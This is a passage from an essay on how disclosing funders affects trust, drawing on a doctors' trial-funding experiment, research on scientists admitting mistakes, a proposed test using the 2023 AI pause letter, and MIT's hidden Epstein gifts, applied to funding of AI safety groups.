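Unlike revealing a scandal, naming a funder may lower trust when nobody has done anything wrong. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or did not mention funding. Doctors thought the company-funded trials were less rigorous than identical trials with no funder named, and were about half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial.

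Some suspicion was reasonable, since drug companies profit from favourable results, but the doctors discounted careful trials as well as sloppy ones. An AI safety group that names Moskovitz as its main donor should expect people to discount its work somewhat too, however good its analysis. In the short run, a group would do better to say nothing about its donors if nobody will ever look them up, but after OpenAI's subpoenas few groups that campaign on AI can count on nobody looking.

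The doctors' experiment compared a company with a government agency. For AI policy, it would be more useful to compare private funders, such as Coefficient Giving, an Anthropic employee and thousands of small donors, because those are the sources a typical group can choose among.

### Who delivers the warning

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, and scientists can admit mistakes without losing the public's trust. In an experiment about psychologists whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce, members of the public trusted those who admitted they were wrong more than those who refused to admit it or did not comment. They were also more willing to support government funding for the work of those who admitted it. This should encourage funders and advisers who need to admit they misjudged a tech leader, though vouching for a fraudster is a less forgivable mistake than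 a failed experiment.

Comparing trust in different messengers, such as a professor, a chief executive and a nonprofit director, would answer only part of the question for AI safety. It could show whether the public trusts Yoshua Bengio more than Sam Altman, but not how people respond to Bengio's warning when Elon Musk has also signed it. Researchers could test this with the 2023 pause letter. One group of readers would see it with Bengio's and Stuart Russell's names, a second would see Musk's name added, and a third would also be told that Musk had funded the organisers. Some readers could then see a reply from the Future of Life Institute that disclosed the money, criticised Musk's company or disowned him, dated either the same week or a year later. The later date would test whether a slow disavowal looks insincere. Legislative staff would be harder to recruit than ordinary voters, but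 their reactions matter most for a bill.

### What MIT's anonymous gifts cost it

The studies of disclosure compare organisations that reveal bad news with organisations that leave it to others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went beyond staying silent and arranged to keep its gifts from the financier Jeffrey Epstein secret. Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution. Goodwin Procter, the law firm that investigated for MIT, reported in January 2020 that he had made ten gifts between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000 in total. He made nine of them, worth $750,000, after his conviction. Most of that $750,000 went to the MIT Media Lab, a research centre run by Joi Ito, and the rest to the physicist and engineering professor Seth Lloyd.

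Three MIT vice presidents learned in 2013 that the Media Lab was taking Epstein's money. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they improvised a rule that the lab could accept his gifts if they stayed anonymous. They had a respectable reason, since they did not want a sex offender to use MIT's name to repair his reputation. But anonymity also hid the gifts from students and staff who would have objected, and it let the administrators take the money without defending the decision to anyone.

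Epstein was arrested again in July 2019 and died in jail in August. Ito publicly apologised that month for taking the money, but did not describe the effort to keep it anonymous. On 6 September *The New Yorker* published emails in which the lab's staff discussed how to hide Epstein's involvement, and Ito resigned the next day. He had stolen the reporter's thunder in a narrow sense, because his apology came before the article, but it left out the most damaging part.

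Goodwin Procter concluded that the administrators had broken no rule, because none applied, but had made serious errors of judgement that badly damaged the MIT community. MIT promised to give charities for survivors of sexual abuse a sum equal to Epstein's donations. The gifts were tiny for a university of MIT's size, and it could have refused them all without cutting a research programme.

Epstein's crimes were so grave that the case can't show how much of the anger came from the secrecy and how much from the money. In August, before the emails appeared, some staff had already decided to leave the Media Lab. Still, Ito kept his job for about three weeks after the news that he had taken the gifts, but resigned one day after the news that he had hidden them.
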